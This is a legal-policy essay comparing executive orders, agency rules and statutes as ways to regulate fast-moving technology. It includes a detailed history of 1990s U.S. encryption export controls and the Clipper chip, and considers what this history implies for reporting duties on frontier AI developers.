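# Executive Action or Statute: How the United States Has Regulated Fast-Moving Technology, and What That Implies for Frontier AI

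## How executive orders, agency rules and statutes are made, challenged and undone

The U.S. government regulates new technology through three main legal instruments. An executive order is a signed directive from the president to federal agencies, and it has only the legal force that the Constitution or a statute gives it. An agency rule is a binding regulation that an agency issues using power delegated by Congress. A statute is a law that both houses of Congress pass and the president signs, or that Congress passes over the president's veto. The government has used these instruments to regulate encryption, biotechnology and the internet, and in recent years frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

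Executive orders, agency rules and statutes differ on three measures. Speed is the time from the event that prompted a policy to the day the policy first bound anyone. Legal challenge covers who can sue, on what grounds, and whether the policy stays in force while the case runs. Reversibility is how easily a later government can cancel the policy or stop enforcing it. Orders tend to be quicker to make and easier to undo than statutes, as is usually expected, but much of the law does not fit this pattern.

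Fast-moving technology makes the trade-off harder. Legal scholars call the lag of law behind technical change the pacing problem, and Larry Downes, in *The Laws of Disruption* (2009), described technology as changing exponentially while law changes in increments. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a harder problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), now known as the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, a government can steer it easily but knows little about its harms. By the time the harms are plain, firms and users have built around the technology, and controlling it has become slow and expensive. The pacing problem is a reason to want a fast instrument, and the Collingridge dilemma is a reason to want one that officials can correct, because early policy will rest on poor information. Neither justifies a policy that the next president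 can abolish for reasons unrelated to new evidence. Unfortunately, under American law, the easier a policy is to correct, the easier it tends to be to abolish.

### Executive orders

The Constitution does not mention executive orders, and no statute gives the president a general power to issue them. According to *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), an introduction written for the Congressional Research Service, an order's force comes from either the president's own powers under Article II of the Constitution or powers delegated by Congress. Few orders on domestic matters rest on the president's own powers alone.

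A president can issue an executive order within days. Under a procedure President Kennedy set in 1962, the Office of Management and Budget circulates a draft among agencies, often through three rounds of comments, and Justice Department lawyers then check its legality. A president who skips these steps faces no legal penalty, and no one has to consult the public.

Once signed, the order binds federal officials, but it reaches a private firm only through powers those officials already hold. Congress has granted some of these powers by statute. The Defense Production Act, for instance, lets the president require companies to put national-defence contracts ahead of other work, and President Trump relied on it in April 2020 to keep meat plants running during the pandemic. Presidents also try to use federal contracts and grants as leverage, with mixed results. In 1996 a federal appeals court struck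 down an order that barred agencies from contracting with employers who permanently replaced strikers. In 2018 another appeals court struck down an order withholding grants from "sanctuary" cities, because Congress alone controls spending and had never let the president add that condition.

The leading case on the limits of such orders is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). President Truman, facing a steel strike during the Korean War, ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies sued and won, six to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that the president's power to issue the order had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that neither supplied it. Judges now rely more on Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion, which Teaching American History's *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer* reprints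 in abridged form. Jackson sorted presidential acts by their relation to Congress:

1. With the express or implied authorisation of Congress, the president's power is at its maximum, and anyone attacking the act carries a heavy burden.
2. Where Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president relies on his own powers in a "zone of twilight". Congressional silence may in practice invite him to act, and the outcome depends heavily on circumstances.
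3. Against the express or implied will of Congress, his power is "at its lowest ebb". A court can uphold him only by finding that Congress has no say in the matter.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the last group because Congress had provided three other routes and Truman had used none of them. An order that imposed duties on AI developers without authority from a statute would belong, at best, in the zone of twilight. Its defenders would have to find a constitutional power over private companies' domestic business, and Truman's lawyers could not do that even in wartime.

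The statute a president cites must also cover what the president did. In February 2025 President Trump began imposing tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which no president had used for tariffs before. On 20 February 2026, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the Supreme Court held six to three that a power to "regulate" imports does not include a power to tax them (Congressional Research Service, *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs*, 2026). Lower courts had ruled against the tariffs months earlier but paused their own rulings, so the tariffs stayed in force for about a year without valid authority. The majority contrasted taxing with the powers the act does confer, such as blocking or prohibiting foreign transactions. A president who used the act to block a technology export would therefore seem to have a much stronger legal basis than one who used it to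 raise revenue.

The Supreme Court has also narrowed what a successful challenger can win. *Trump v. CASA* (June 2025) arose from an order restricting birthright citizenship. The justices held, six to three, that federal courts probably lack the power to issue universal injunctions, which stop the government from enforcing a policy against anyone. Relief now goes to the people who sued, or to a class if a court certifies one. This is a big change for policies covering millions of people, but a smaller one for a policy covering a handful of frontier AI developers, each with the money to sue.

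An executive order does not lapse when its author leaves office, but the next president can normally revoke it immediately by issuing another order, without consulting anybody. Richards gives an example. In April 1992 President George H. W. Bush required federal contractors to post a notice telling workers that they need not join a union. Clinton revoked that order in February 1993, George W. Bush revoked Clinton's in February 2001, and Obama revoked George W. Bush's in January 2009, each within weeks of taking office.

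Revoking an executive order does not by itself repeal the binding rules that agencies issued in response to it. Congress can also preserve an order by writing it into law or approving it after the fact. In *United States v. Alaska* (1997), the Supreme Court treated the Alaska Statehood Act as ratifying President Harding's 1923 order creating an oil reserve, whether or not Harding had the authority to create it when he signed the order.

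### Agency rules

A valid agency rule binds private parties just as a statute does, so long as Congress has delegated the power to make it. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency first publishes a proposed rule, with its legal basis, in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Anyone may comment, typically for at least 30 days. The agency considers the comments, may change the text, and publishes a final rule with its reasons and its responses to the comments. The rule ordinarily takes effect no sooner than 30 days after that. The Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process*, updated in July 2026, also describes a review that the act does not require. Since 1981 a White House office, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, has reviewed significant rules in draft and final form for their costs,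 their benefits and their fit with the president's policies.

Estimates of how long rulemaking takes vary by a factor of four, mostly because researchers count from different starting points and study different rules. The Regulatory Review's *Is the Rulemaking Process Really a Quagmire?* (2013) reports a median of 12 months and a mean of 18, counted from the announced draft. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) reports the advocacy group Public Citizen's finding that economically significant rules take about two and a half years from their first listing on the government's regulatory agenda, and almost four years at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). *Federal Rulemaking* (2009), by Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office, examined 16 rules and found an average of about four years, with a range from one year to nearly fourteen. This section measures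 speed from the event that prompted the rule, which is earlier than any of these starting points, so rules take even longer by its measure.

Agencies can skip the comment period, and often do. The Administrative Procedure Act exempts rules on grants and contracts, as well as rules on military and foreign affairs, which matters for export controls. An agency may also skip comment for "good cause", when the procedure would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking*, agencies issued about 35% of major rules and 44% of other rules between 2003 and 2010 without first publishing a proposal.

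Courts read the good-cause exception narrowly and look for evidence that a rule is urgent. They accepted it for aviation security rules after the attacks of September 2001, and for helicopter tour rules after seven accidents in a year. They rejected it for a pipeline construction rule that federal energy regulators had rushed out because they feared companies would hurry to build before a permanent rule arrived. The regulators offered only their own expert prediction, and the court wanted evidence. An agency that rushed out an AI rule based only on a forecast would face the same objection. This is a legal version of the Collingridge dilemma, because the agency lacks the evidence it needs to act quickly until harm has occurred.

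Still, an agency can put a rule into effect and replace it before a court decides whether it was lawful. In July 2025 the EPA used an interim final rule, which takes effect at once and invites comments afterwards, to extend compliance deadlines for methane limits on oil and gas sites. Environmental groups sued. The EPA finalised the rule in December, and the court dismissed the challenge to the interim version as moot without deciding whether skipping prior comment had been lawful. *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration* (Hart-Curran and Kranz, 2026) documents this case and another on steel-mill emissions, in which the judges did not treat the challenge to the interim rule as moot.

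A challenger can attack a rule's procedure, reasoning, constitutionality or statutory authority. Two recent Supreme Court decisions have strengthened challenges to statutory authority. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), a case about power-plant emissions, the Court applied the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to take an unprecedented step of vast economic and political importance and can't rely on a vague phrase in an old statute. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court ended *Chevron* deference, the 40-year-old practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law, so judges now decide for themselves what the law means. They still respect plainly written delegations from Congress, and *Loper Bright* left in place earlier rulings that had upheld particular agency actions.

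After the tariff case, it is less certain how much the major questions doctrine adds to ordinary statutory interpretation. Chief Justice Roberts relied on the doctrine, but only two other justices joined that part of his opinion. Justice Kagan and two colleagues reached the same result by reading the statute in the ordinary way. With or without the doctrine, an agency that stretches an old law to cover frontier AI takes a bigger risk than it would have in 2020.

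If the challenge succeeds, the court may order vacatur, which cancels the rule for everyone. The majority in *CASA* expressly left open whether courts may do this, and district courts still do. In 2026 a federal court in Washington vacated parts of an immigration-appeals rule that the Justice Department had issued without first taking public comment. The government has appealed.

### Reversing a rule

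To repeal a rule, an agency must follow the same procedure it used to make the rule and give reasons that survive judicial review. The Supreme Court established the requirement to give such reasons in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). The Reagan administration had rescinded a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. Regulators doubted that the belts would work as planned, but they never explained why they were dropping airbags too, and the Court rejected the rescission.

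*FCC v. Fox* (2009) eased the burden somewhat. An agency must acknowledge that it is changing course and give good reasons, but it need not prove the new policy better than the old one. It must explain more fully if it contradicts its own earlier findings of fact or upsets people who have seriously relied on the old policy. In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents* (2020), the Court stopped the government from ending a programme protecting people who had come to the country illegally as children. It held that officials had to weigh people's reliance on the programme and narrower alternatives, even though they had concluded that the programme was unlawful. These cases give a rule some protection, which grows as people have longer to rely on it.

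The second Trump administration has looked for ways around these requirements. In a memorandum of 9 April 2025 (GovInfo 2025), the president directed agencies to repeal "facially unlawful" regulations without comment, on the theory that comment is unnecessary when the law compels repeal. Hart-Curran and Kranz find that few agencies have used the theory. They argue that it's weak where an agency has any choice, because an agency revising its own reading of a statute could instead amend the rule or repeal only part of it.

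The same administration has also cited the president's instruction as sufficient reason for an agency to act. The Energy Department repealed a showerhead standard on that basis within a week of an executive order, and nobody sued, perhaps because nearly every showerhead already complied. In December 2025, a federal court in Massachusetts rejected agencies' use of the same reasoning to justify a pause on wind-energy permits. The appeals court in Washington has since been more lenient in one case, where it agreed that the statute left the agency no discretion.

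Congress has a quicker way to overturn a rule. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, agencies must send their rules to both houses, which may then pass a joint resolution of disapproval. Like any law, the resolution needs the president's signature or a veto override, but it can't be filibustered in the Senate. Thirty senators can force it out of committee, debate is limited to ten hours, and a simple majority decides. The Senate has 60 session days to use this fast track. If Congress adjourns for the year before the period ends, a new one starts in the next session, so a new Congress can use the fast track against rules from the last months of the previous administration.

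Disapproval does more than repeal a rule. The law treats the rule as though it had never taken effect, and the agency may not reissue it in "substantially the same" form unless Congress passes a new statute allowing it. No one has settled what "substantially the same" means or whether courts may decide the question. The Labor Department in 2019 and the Securities and Exchange Commission in 2021 each reissued a disapproved rule, and agencies in such cases have argued that the new version differed enough. The act does not cover presidential orders.

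Congress rarely used this power in the act's first two decades. But by October 2026 it had overturned 43 rules, 23 of them in the Congress that began in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Review Act (CRA)*. An agency that finishes a rule in the final months of a presidency therefore takes a risk. If Congress overturns the rule, the agency's next leaders will have less power than if the agency had done nothing.

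### Statutes

A bill must pass the House of Representatives and the Senate in identical form. The House needs only a simple majority. In the Senate, opponents can filibuster most bills by prolonging debate indefinitely, and ending debate takes 60 of the 100 votes. If the president vetoes the bill, Congress can override the veto with a two-thirds vote in each house. Resolutions under the Congressional Review Act and certain budget bills cannot be filibustered, but an AI safety regime would fit poorly in such a budget bill.

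Statutes take time because they need agreement among people who can each block them. A shock can briefly produce that agreement. The USA PATRIOT Act, which widened surveillance powers, became law 45 days after the September 2001 attacks. Without a shock, a bill can wait indefinitely. Justice Jackson described the result of congressional inaction in *Youngstown*, where he wrote that "only Congress itself can prevent power from slipping through its fingers."

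A statute is open to fewer kinds of legal challenge than an agency rule. Courts cannot overturn it for poor reasoning or too little public comment, so challengers must argue that it violates the Constitution or dispute how officials apply it.

A repeal must pass both houses and is subject to the same filibuster and veto as the original law, so a minority large enough to block a law can also block its repeal. Congress can't authorize the president to bypass this process. In 1996 it gave him a line-item veto, a power to cancel particular provisions of laws he had signed, and the Supreme Court struck it down in *Clinton v. New York* (1998). Congress can make a law easier to end by including a sunset clause, under which the law expires on a set date unless Congress renews it.

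Statutes and rules still need someone to enforce them. Congress used to protect some enforcers from the White House by putting them on commissions whose members the president could remove only for cause. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court held six to three that this protection is unconstitutional for members of the Federal Trade Commission, and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had allowed it. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably remove members of dozens of similar bodies without cause. The Federal Reserve kept its protection in a separate ruling that day. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, describes that ruling as a narrow one about a governor's chance to answer the charges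 against her.

Congress can still require a quorum or a supermajority vote before a commission acts. These requirements are better at stopping a commission than at making it enforce anything. Congress can also take back the power it delegated, though Justice Gorsuch pointed out that this would probably need enough votes to override a veto.

### One duty, three instruments

Suppose that in March of a president's second year an AI system causes a serious accident, and the government wants every frontier-model developer to send its safety-test results to the Commerce Department before releasing a model. The dates below are invented, but the steps are those just described.

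The president could sign an order in April. If no statute supports it, Commerce can only invite developers to report, and perhaps steer government purchases towards those that do. A developer with no federal customers has no obligation to report. If an existing statute lets the government demand information from industry, Commerce can issue demands by July, four months after the accident. A developer that objects can sue the commerce secretary, since the Administrative Procedure Act does not cover the president, and argue that the statute was not meant for this purpose. If it wins, under *CASA* the injunction may protect only that developer. The others must keep reporting until they sue and win too, or until the next president revokes the order, which could happen on inauguration day, less than three years after the accident.

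Commerce could instead write a rule, if it can point to a delegation from Congress. It proposes the rule in December, takes comments for 60 days, and publishes a final version the following October after White House review. The duty takes effect in November, 20 months after the accident. That would be a respectable pace for federal rulemaking, although developers will have replaced their leading models by then. An interim final rule could have bound them by May of the second year. The accident would be better evidence of an emergency than any forecast, but a judge would still ask why even a short comment period was impossible.

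Developers would then challenge the delegation of authority to Commerce in court. After *Loper Bright*, the court interprets the statute without deferring to the agency, and it may vacate the rule for all developers if it finds that Commerce lacked authority. If the rule survives, a later administration that opposes it has to propose repeal, take comments and explain the change, which could easily take a year or two. Meanwhile, Commerce can postpone deadlines through an interim rule or decline to pursue violators. If the final rule had slipped by a year, into the last autumn of the presidency, the new Congress could have cancelled it by simple majorities and barred Commerce from issuing anything substantially the same.

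A statute needs the votes of 60 senators, and most likely no bill will pass. If one passes in December of the third year and the duty begins six months later, it takes effect 27 months after the accident. A developer can argue that the duty violates the First Amendment by compelling it to speak, but it can't challenge the statute on the ground that Congress skipped a procedural step. The next president can't revoke the duty, and 41 senators can block its repeal.

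The drafters still face the pacing problem. If they write a numerical definition of "frontier model" into the text, it will become outdated, and changing it takes another act of Congress. If they let Commerce update the definition, a later secretary can use that power to narrow the duty until it covers almost nobody, subject only to notice, comment and a reasoned explanation. The secretary serves at the president's pleasure and may decline to pursue developers that report late or not at all. Congress can respond with hearings and budget conditions, and private parties can sue only if Congress gave them that right.

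## Encryption export controls, 1993–2000

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For most of its history, governments and armies were its main users, but by the 1990s ordinary companies also needed it to protect bank transfers, email and online purchases. The U.S. government spent that decade trying to keep strong encryption from spreading abroad, first under an arms-control statute and then under an executive order and agency rules. In January 2000 it abandoned most of that effort by issuing another rule. Congress never passed a law on the question, and no court issued a final judgment that forced the change.

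### Encryption on the Munitions List

The Arms Export Control Act of 1976 lets the president decide which items count as "defense articles" and control their export. Presidents delegated that power to the State Department, which kept the list of controlled items, the U.S. Munitions List. The list included encryption software alongside tanks, body armour and radar. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, wanted encryption software on the list because foreign governments and terrorist groups that adopted good encryption would be harder to monitor.

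Anyone exporting a listed item needed a licence, which officials granted or refused case by case. An exporter unsure whether a product was on the list could ask the department for a ruling. From 1992, mass-market software was easier to export if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so a 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion, few enough for a well-equipped attacker to try them all.

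Philip Karn, an engineer, tested the system in 1994 by asking the State Department about *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier. The book prints source code, the text of a program as programmers write it, for several encryption methods. The department replied within three weeks that the book needed no licence. Karn then asked about a diskette containing the same code, and officials classed it as a defence article. He lost two appeals within the department, the second in June 1995, fifteen months after he asked about the diskette.

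Karn sued under the Administrative Procedure Act, arguing that officials had acted arbitrarily in treating a book and a disk of the same code differently. In March 1996, Judge Richey dismissed that claim in *Karn v. US Dept. of State* because Congress had barred judicial review of decisions to designate items as defence articles. Karn had replied that the bar protected only the published list, not a decision that a particular disk fell within it. Richey rejected that reading because he thought it would let every disappointed exporter sue.

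Both sides agreed that the bar could not block constitutional claims, so Karn's free-speech argument survived. Richey assumed that source code was speech but found that the government was regulating the disk because it helped foreigners encrypt, not because of any ideas it expressed. He therefore applied the lenient test from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), a case about burning draft cards. A restriction passes that test if it serves a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and limits speech no more than necessary. Karn pointed out that foreigners could already get the code from the book and the internet. Richey called this a disagreement with the president's foreign policy, which he would not review.

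### The Clipper chip

Export controls did not stop Americans from using any encryption they liked at home, which worried the FBI. On 16 April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, a government-designed microchip that would encrypt telephone calls while leaving the police a way to listen. Officials set out how this "key escrow" would work in the White House's *Public Encryption Management* (1993):

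1. Each chip encrypts a call with a key chosen for that call.
2. The chip then encrypts the call key with a second key, unique to that chip. It sends the result with the call, together with the chip's serial number, encrypted under a "family key" common to all the chips.
3. When a factory makes a chip, it splits the chip's unique key into two parts and deposits them with two separate custodians.
4. Police with a wiretap order record the call and use the family key to read the serial number. They take the number and the order to both custodians.
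5. The two parts together give the chip's unique key, which unlocks the call key, which unlocks the conversation.

No statute let the president require companies to install the chip, so his directive told the attorney general to request that manufacturers use it and to buy several thousand devices, in the hope that government purchases would create a market. It also told the Commerce Department to write a standard for federal purchases within six months.

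The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) proposed an escrowed encryption standard in July 1993 and received 320 comments. Nearly all those from industry and individuals were hostile, according to NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994). Many feared that the standard was a first step towards banning other encryption. Others distrusted its encryption method, later known as Skipjack, because the government kept it secret. NIST replied that secrecy was essential, because anyone who knew the method could build devices that used it without depositing keys. It also noted that the standard was voluntary, even for federal agencies.

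The standard took effect on 11 March 1994, almost eleven months after the announcement. NIST estimated that the escrow system would cost $14 million to set up and $16 million a year to run.

Three months later Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed how to get around its escrow system. A receiving chip would decrypt a message only if a valid-looking access package came with it, but it checked validity with a 16-bit checksum, a number computed from the package's contents that has only 65,536 possible values. Blaze fed random packages to a test device until one passed, which took about 42 minutes on average. A user could then send the fake package and get the government's strong encryption, while the police would recover only nonsense. The delay made the method awkward for phone calls but tolerable for stored files or email. The attack did not let anyone eavesdrop, but it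 showed that criminals could use the chip and keep the police out, which defeated the purpose of escrow.

The Justice Department bought about 9,000 of AT&T's Clipper telephone devices, but few private customers bought them, because software without escrow was cheaper and foreign buyers had little reason to want a phone whose keys the U.S. government held. The standard lasted 21 years but hardly ever governed anyone's conduct, and interest in it had faded long before NIST formally withdrew it in 2015.

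### Executive Order 13026

The administration still had export control, which firms could not ignore, and in 1996 it used it to pursue the same goal. On 15 November President Clinton signed Executive Order 13026 and a memorandum moving non-military encryption from the State Department's Munitions List to the Commerce Department's list of "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. In the memorandum, the White House (1996) cited the growing use of encryption for legitimate privacy and the importance of the market to the U.S. economy. In *President Takes First Steps Towards Clipper 3.1.1* (1996), the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, objected that American products sold worldwide would still have to conform to export controls, and that key recovery would create a global surveillance system without privacy safeguards.

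The Bureau of Export Administration carried out the order through a rule, *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996), which took effect on 30 December, the day it was published and 45 days after the order. Commerce skipped prior public comment under the exemption for military and foreign affairs, and invited comments afterwards. The old controls applied until the new ones replaced them.

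The new rule let a firm export products with keys of up to 56 bits, the length used in the government's own Data Encryption Standard (DES), if it promised to build or market "key recovery" products. These products let officials with legal authority read a user's messages without the user's knowledge. The firm had to submit a business plan, and Commerce would check its progress against agreed milestones every six months before renewing the permission. This arrangement would end on 31 December 1998. Products that already had key recovery could use longer keys. Other strong encryption still needed a licence for every destination except Canada.

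Publishing encryption code on the internet counted as exporting it, unless the publisher checked that each computer requesting it was inside the United States and made each recipient acknowledge the controls. Encryption software that was already public lost the exemption that public software usually had. Printed source code remained uncontrolled, although officials reserved the option of controlling print that a computer could easily scan. In 1997 the makers of PGP, a popular encryption program, shipped its source code to Europe as printed books, and volunteers there scanned the pages and rebuilt the program.

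Clinton justified this treatment by arguing that encryption software needed control because of its "functional capacity" to encrypt information on a computer, not because of any ideas it might convey. The government had won *Karn* with essentially the same reasoning. The export statute also ordinarily required officials to consider whether foreign buyers could get comparable goods elsewhere. Clinton declared those provisions inapplicable because he had determined that encryption exports could do harm even where comparable foreign products existed, and that courts could not examine the question without exposing classified information.

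### Bernstein and Junger

The move to Commerce disrupted two lawsuits. In January 1997 the federal appeals court in Washington sent Karn's case back to the lower court, because the Arms Export Control Act's bar on judicial review no longer covered his disk. Daniel Bernstein had filed the second suit over Snuffle, an encryption program he wrote as a graduate student at Berkeley. When he asked in 1992 whether he could publish it, officials told him that he needed an arms licence. In December 1996 Judge Patel (1996) held in *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* that the State Department's licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking. The president had already ordered the transfer to Commerce. Three weeks after the ruling, the Commerce rule replaced the scheme she had struck down, so Bernstein had to amend his complaint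 and begin again.

Bernstein won again in August 1997. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (1997) barred Commerce from enforcing the provisions it held invalid, but a stay suspended the injunction during the appeal. Judge Patel wrote that there is "no clear line between communication and its consequences", and criticised both sides for pretending otherwise. In her view, the government could regulate source code, but only within the limits of the First Amendment.

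On 6 May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed with the district judge by two votes to one. The government had argued that code is a tool for controlling computers. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, Judge Fletcher (1999) answered that programmers write source code for other people to read, and that cryptographers use it to state ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. She warned that if speech lost constitutional protection merely because it had some function, the government might one day license speech because computers can obey spoken commands.

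Officials could refuse a licence whenever an export seemed inconsistent with national security or foreign policy interests, which Fletcher considered almost no limit. The Supreme Court had held in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, that a licensing scheme for speech needs a short, fixed deadline and prompt review by a court. Commerce had 90 days to resolve an application or refer it to the president, but the president had no deadline, and applicants could not seek judicial review of a final refusal. The features that made export control quick and hard to challenge therefore made it unconstitutional when officials applied it to speech.

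Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He regarded source code mainly as a component for building an encryption machine, and thought that Bernstein could challenge only what the government had done to him, not the regulations as a whole. The disagreement with *Karn* was narrower than the opposite results suggest, because Richey had been willing to assume that code was speech. He and Fletcher differed over whether to examine the government's purpose or the discretion it had given its licensing officials. Fletcher expressed no view on object code, the strings of ones and zeros that a computer runs directly. An AI model's weights resemble object code more than a program written for people to read.

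The Justice Department asked for a rehearing in June. On 30 September 1999, Chief Judge Hug (1999) issued a two-sentence order in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* announcing that a larger panel would rehear the case and that the court had withdrawn the May opinion. The government then asked to postpone the argument, and the court moved it to March 2000. Commerce had issued new rules by then, and the court sent the case back to Patel without deciding it. Bernstein challenged the new rules too, but in 2003 the court dismissed the case because the government had made no concrete threat to enforce them against him.

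Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, had sued in 1996 because he wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. Commerce told him he could export a printed textbook chapter containing such code but would need a licence for an electronic copy. A district judge ruled against him in 1998, finding code too functional to count as protected speech. The appeals court reversed unanimously on 4 April 2000. In *Junger v. Daley*, Chief Judge Martin (2000) compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. He held that the First Amendment protects source code, but its function matters when a court weighs the government's reasons for regulating it. The government would have to show that the harms were real and that the regulation would reduce them. Because Commerce had changed the rules in January, Martin sent the case back without deciding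 whether the controls met that test.

*Junger* therefore became the surviving appellate precedent, though Junger did not win an order against the government. Twice in this litigation, the government issued new rules before an appeals court could finally decide whether the old ones were valid.

### The SAFE Act and the machine that broke DES

Congress could have ended the controls by statute. Representative Bob Goodlatte, a Virginia Republican, sponsored the Security and Freedom Through Encryption (SAFE) Act, which would have protected Americans' right to use any encryption, prohibited the government from requiring key escrow, and allowed the export of widely available encryption products. The 1999 version had 258 cosponsors, a majority of the 435-member House.

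The bill had to pass through five House committees. In 1997 two of them reported versions that contradicted its purpose. The National Security Committee strengthened the president's power over exports. The Intelligence Committee went further and proposed requiring that, from 2000 onwards, encryption sold inside the United States give the police immediate access to messages. The chairman of the Rules Committee, which controls what reaches the House floor, opposed the original bill, and it never got a floor vote. In 1999 the committees again reported rival versions.

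Senators were divided between bills that relaxed controls and bills that promoted key recovery, and the administration opposed Goodlatte's bill. Even if every cosponsor had voted with him, he would have been 31 votes short of the 290 needed in the House to override a veto. Cosponsoring a popular bill carried little risk, so the number of cosponsors probably overstated how many members would have defied the FBI and the NSA in a recorded vote.

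The technical basis for the 56-bit limit collapsed in July 1998, when the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that had backed Bernstein's suit, unveiled a machine built to break DES by trying every key. The machine cost less than $250,000, used about 1,800 custom chips and tested about 88 billion keys a second. A 56-bit DES key has roughly 72 quadrillion possible values, so a full search would have taken about nine and a half days. In a public contest, the machine found the key in 56 hours, after trying about a quarter of the possible keys. At the same speed, it could have tried every 40-bit key in about 13 seconds.

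A small non-profit had built a machine that could break 56-bit encryption for less than the price of many houses. Foreign intelligence services could certainly afford the same, so firms that promised key recovery were getting permission to export products that rival governments could read. In September 1998 the administration announced that firms could export 56-bit products after a single review, with no key-recovery promise. Commerce put this into a rule on 31 December, the day the original offer expired. The administration also let exporters sell stronger products to banks and certain other industries. The machine surely embarrassed defenders of the 56-bit limit, but it may not have caused the change, since firms had been lobbying for relief for years and the two-year deal was ending anyway.

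### The January 2000 rule

On 16 September 1999 the White House announced that it would drop most of the remaining limits. Commerce published the new rule on 14 January 2000, effective immediately. Companies could export encryption of any key length to private customers in most countries after one technical review. They could also export retail products to foreign governments. Anyone could post publicly available source code online after notifying Commerce where to find it. Sales to embargoed countries remained illegal, and exporters of some products had to file reports.

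Litigation was one of four pressures on the administration that historians can point to. The courts came close to forcing a change in policy but never did. A stay had suspended Patel's injunction, the Ninth Circuit withdrew Fletcher's opinion two weeks after the White House announcement, and Martin ruled three months after the new rule. Still, the threat of litigation probably explains why the new rule treated published source code so generously, since that was what Karn, Bernstein and Junger had wanted to release. The concession also kept the Supreme Court from reviewing the government's wider licensing powers.

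The availability of foreign encryption products was the best argument against the controls. A survey by researchers at George Washington University in June 1999 counted 805 encryption products from 35 foreign countries, at least 167 of them strong. Yet foreign products had also existed in 1996, when Clinton declared their availability irrelevant, so supply alone cannot explain the change in policy. Ignoring foreign supply had since become more damaging. Online commerce had become a large business, software companies could show that the controls lost them sales without keeping encryption from anyone, and hardly any customers wanted key recovery.

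The most plausible explanation is that the administration relaxed the controls mainly because of pressure from industry, which cited foreign competition as evidence and used the House majority behind the SAFE Act as a threat. The timing is consistent with this, since all five committees had reported the bill by the end of July 1999 and the administration announced the change seven weeks later, before the House could vote. A statute would have permanently taken away the president's discretion. By issuing a rule, the administration gave exporters most of what they wanted while keeping the power to impose controls again.

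No president has restored the old limits on encryption exports. George W. Bush's Commerce Department continued to loosen them, and in June 2002 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions and Clarifications to Encryption Controls in the Export Administration Regulations* (2002) extended easier mass-market treatment to stronger products. A later administration could have reversed the 2000 rule without public comment, but by then strong encryption was in browsers and operating systems worldwide, so the policy was close to permanent in practice.

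### Emergency powers and the 2018 statute

Throughout these changes, Commerce was applying an export statute that had expired. Congress had put a sunset clause in the Export Administration Act of 1979, and the act lapsed on 20 August 1994 because lawmakers could not agree on a replacement. The day before, Clinton had declared a national emergency under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and ordered the existing export rules to continue. In *Letter to Congressional Leaders on Encryption Products Export Controls* (Clinton, 1996), he explained that the emergency order rested on the act's expiry. He used the same emergency as authority for the encryption order.

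Bernstein had argued that the president abused his emergency powers, because nothing resembling an emergency had occurred. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California declined to second-guess the president's declaration. Earlier presidents had filled similar gaps in 1983 and 1990, and Congress had not stopped them. The court did review how Commerce used the power. It held that the emergency statute's exemption for "informational materials", which include publications and CD-ROMs, did not extend to items controlled under the national security and foreign policy provisions of the lapsed 1979 act. Bernstein won only on First Amendment grounds.

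Presidents had to renew the emergency every year, and did. Congress revived the 1979 act in November 2000, but only until August 2001, when President Bush declared a new emergency. The Senate passed a full replacement by 85 votes to 14 on 6 September 2001. After the September 11 attacks, loosening trade in sensitive goods became much less appealing, and the House never passed the bill. Export controls ran on emergency powers for another 17 years. The sunset clause was supposed to make Congress reconsider the policy, but it left the decision to the president, who had strong reasons to keep the controls.

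Congress replaced the arrangement with the Export Control Reform Act, which President Trump signed on 13 August 2018 as part of the annual defence bill. The act kept existing rules in force and told the government to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security and control their export, after giving the public notice and a chance to comment. It exempted most other controls from notice and comment and from ordinary review under the Administrative Procedure Act, so challengers must rely mainly on the Constitution or on claims that officials exceeded their authority under the statute. The act has no general expiry date, and it gives Commerce powers very similar to those it used to control encryption in 1996. Commerce applied them to AI models in June 2026.

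## Genetic engineering rules built on existing law, 1974–2026

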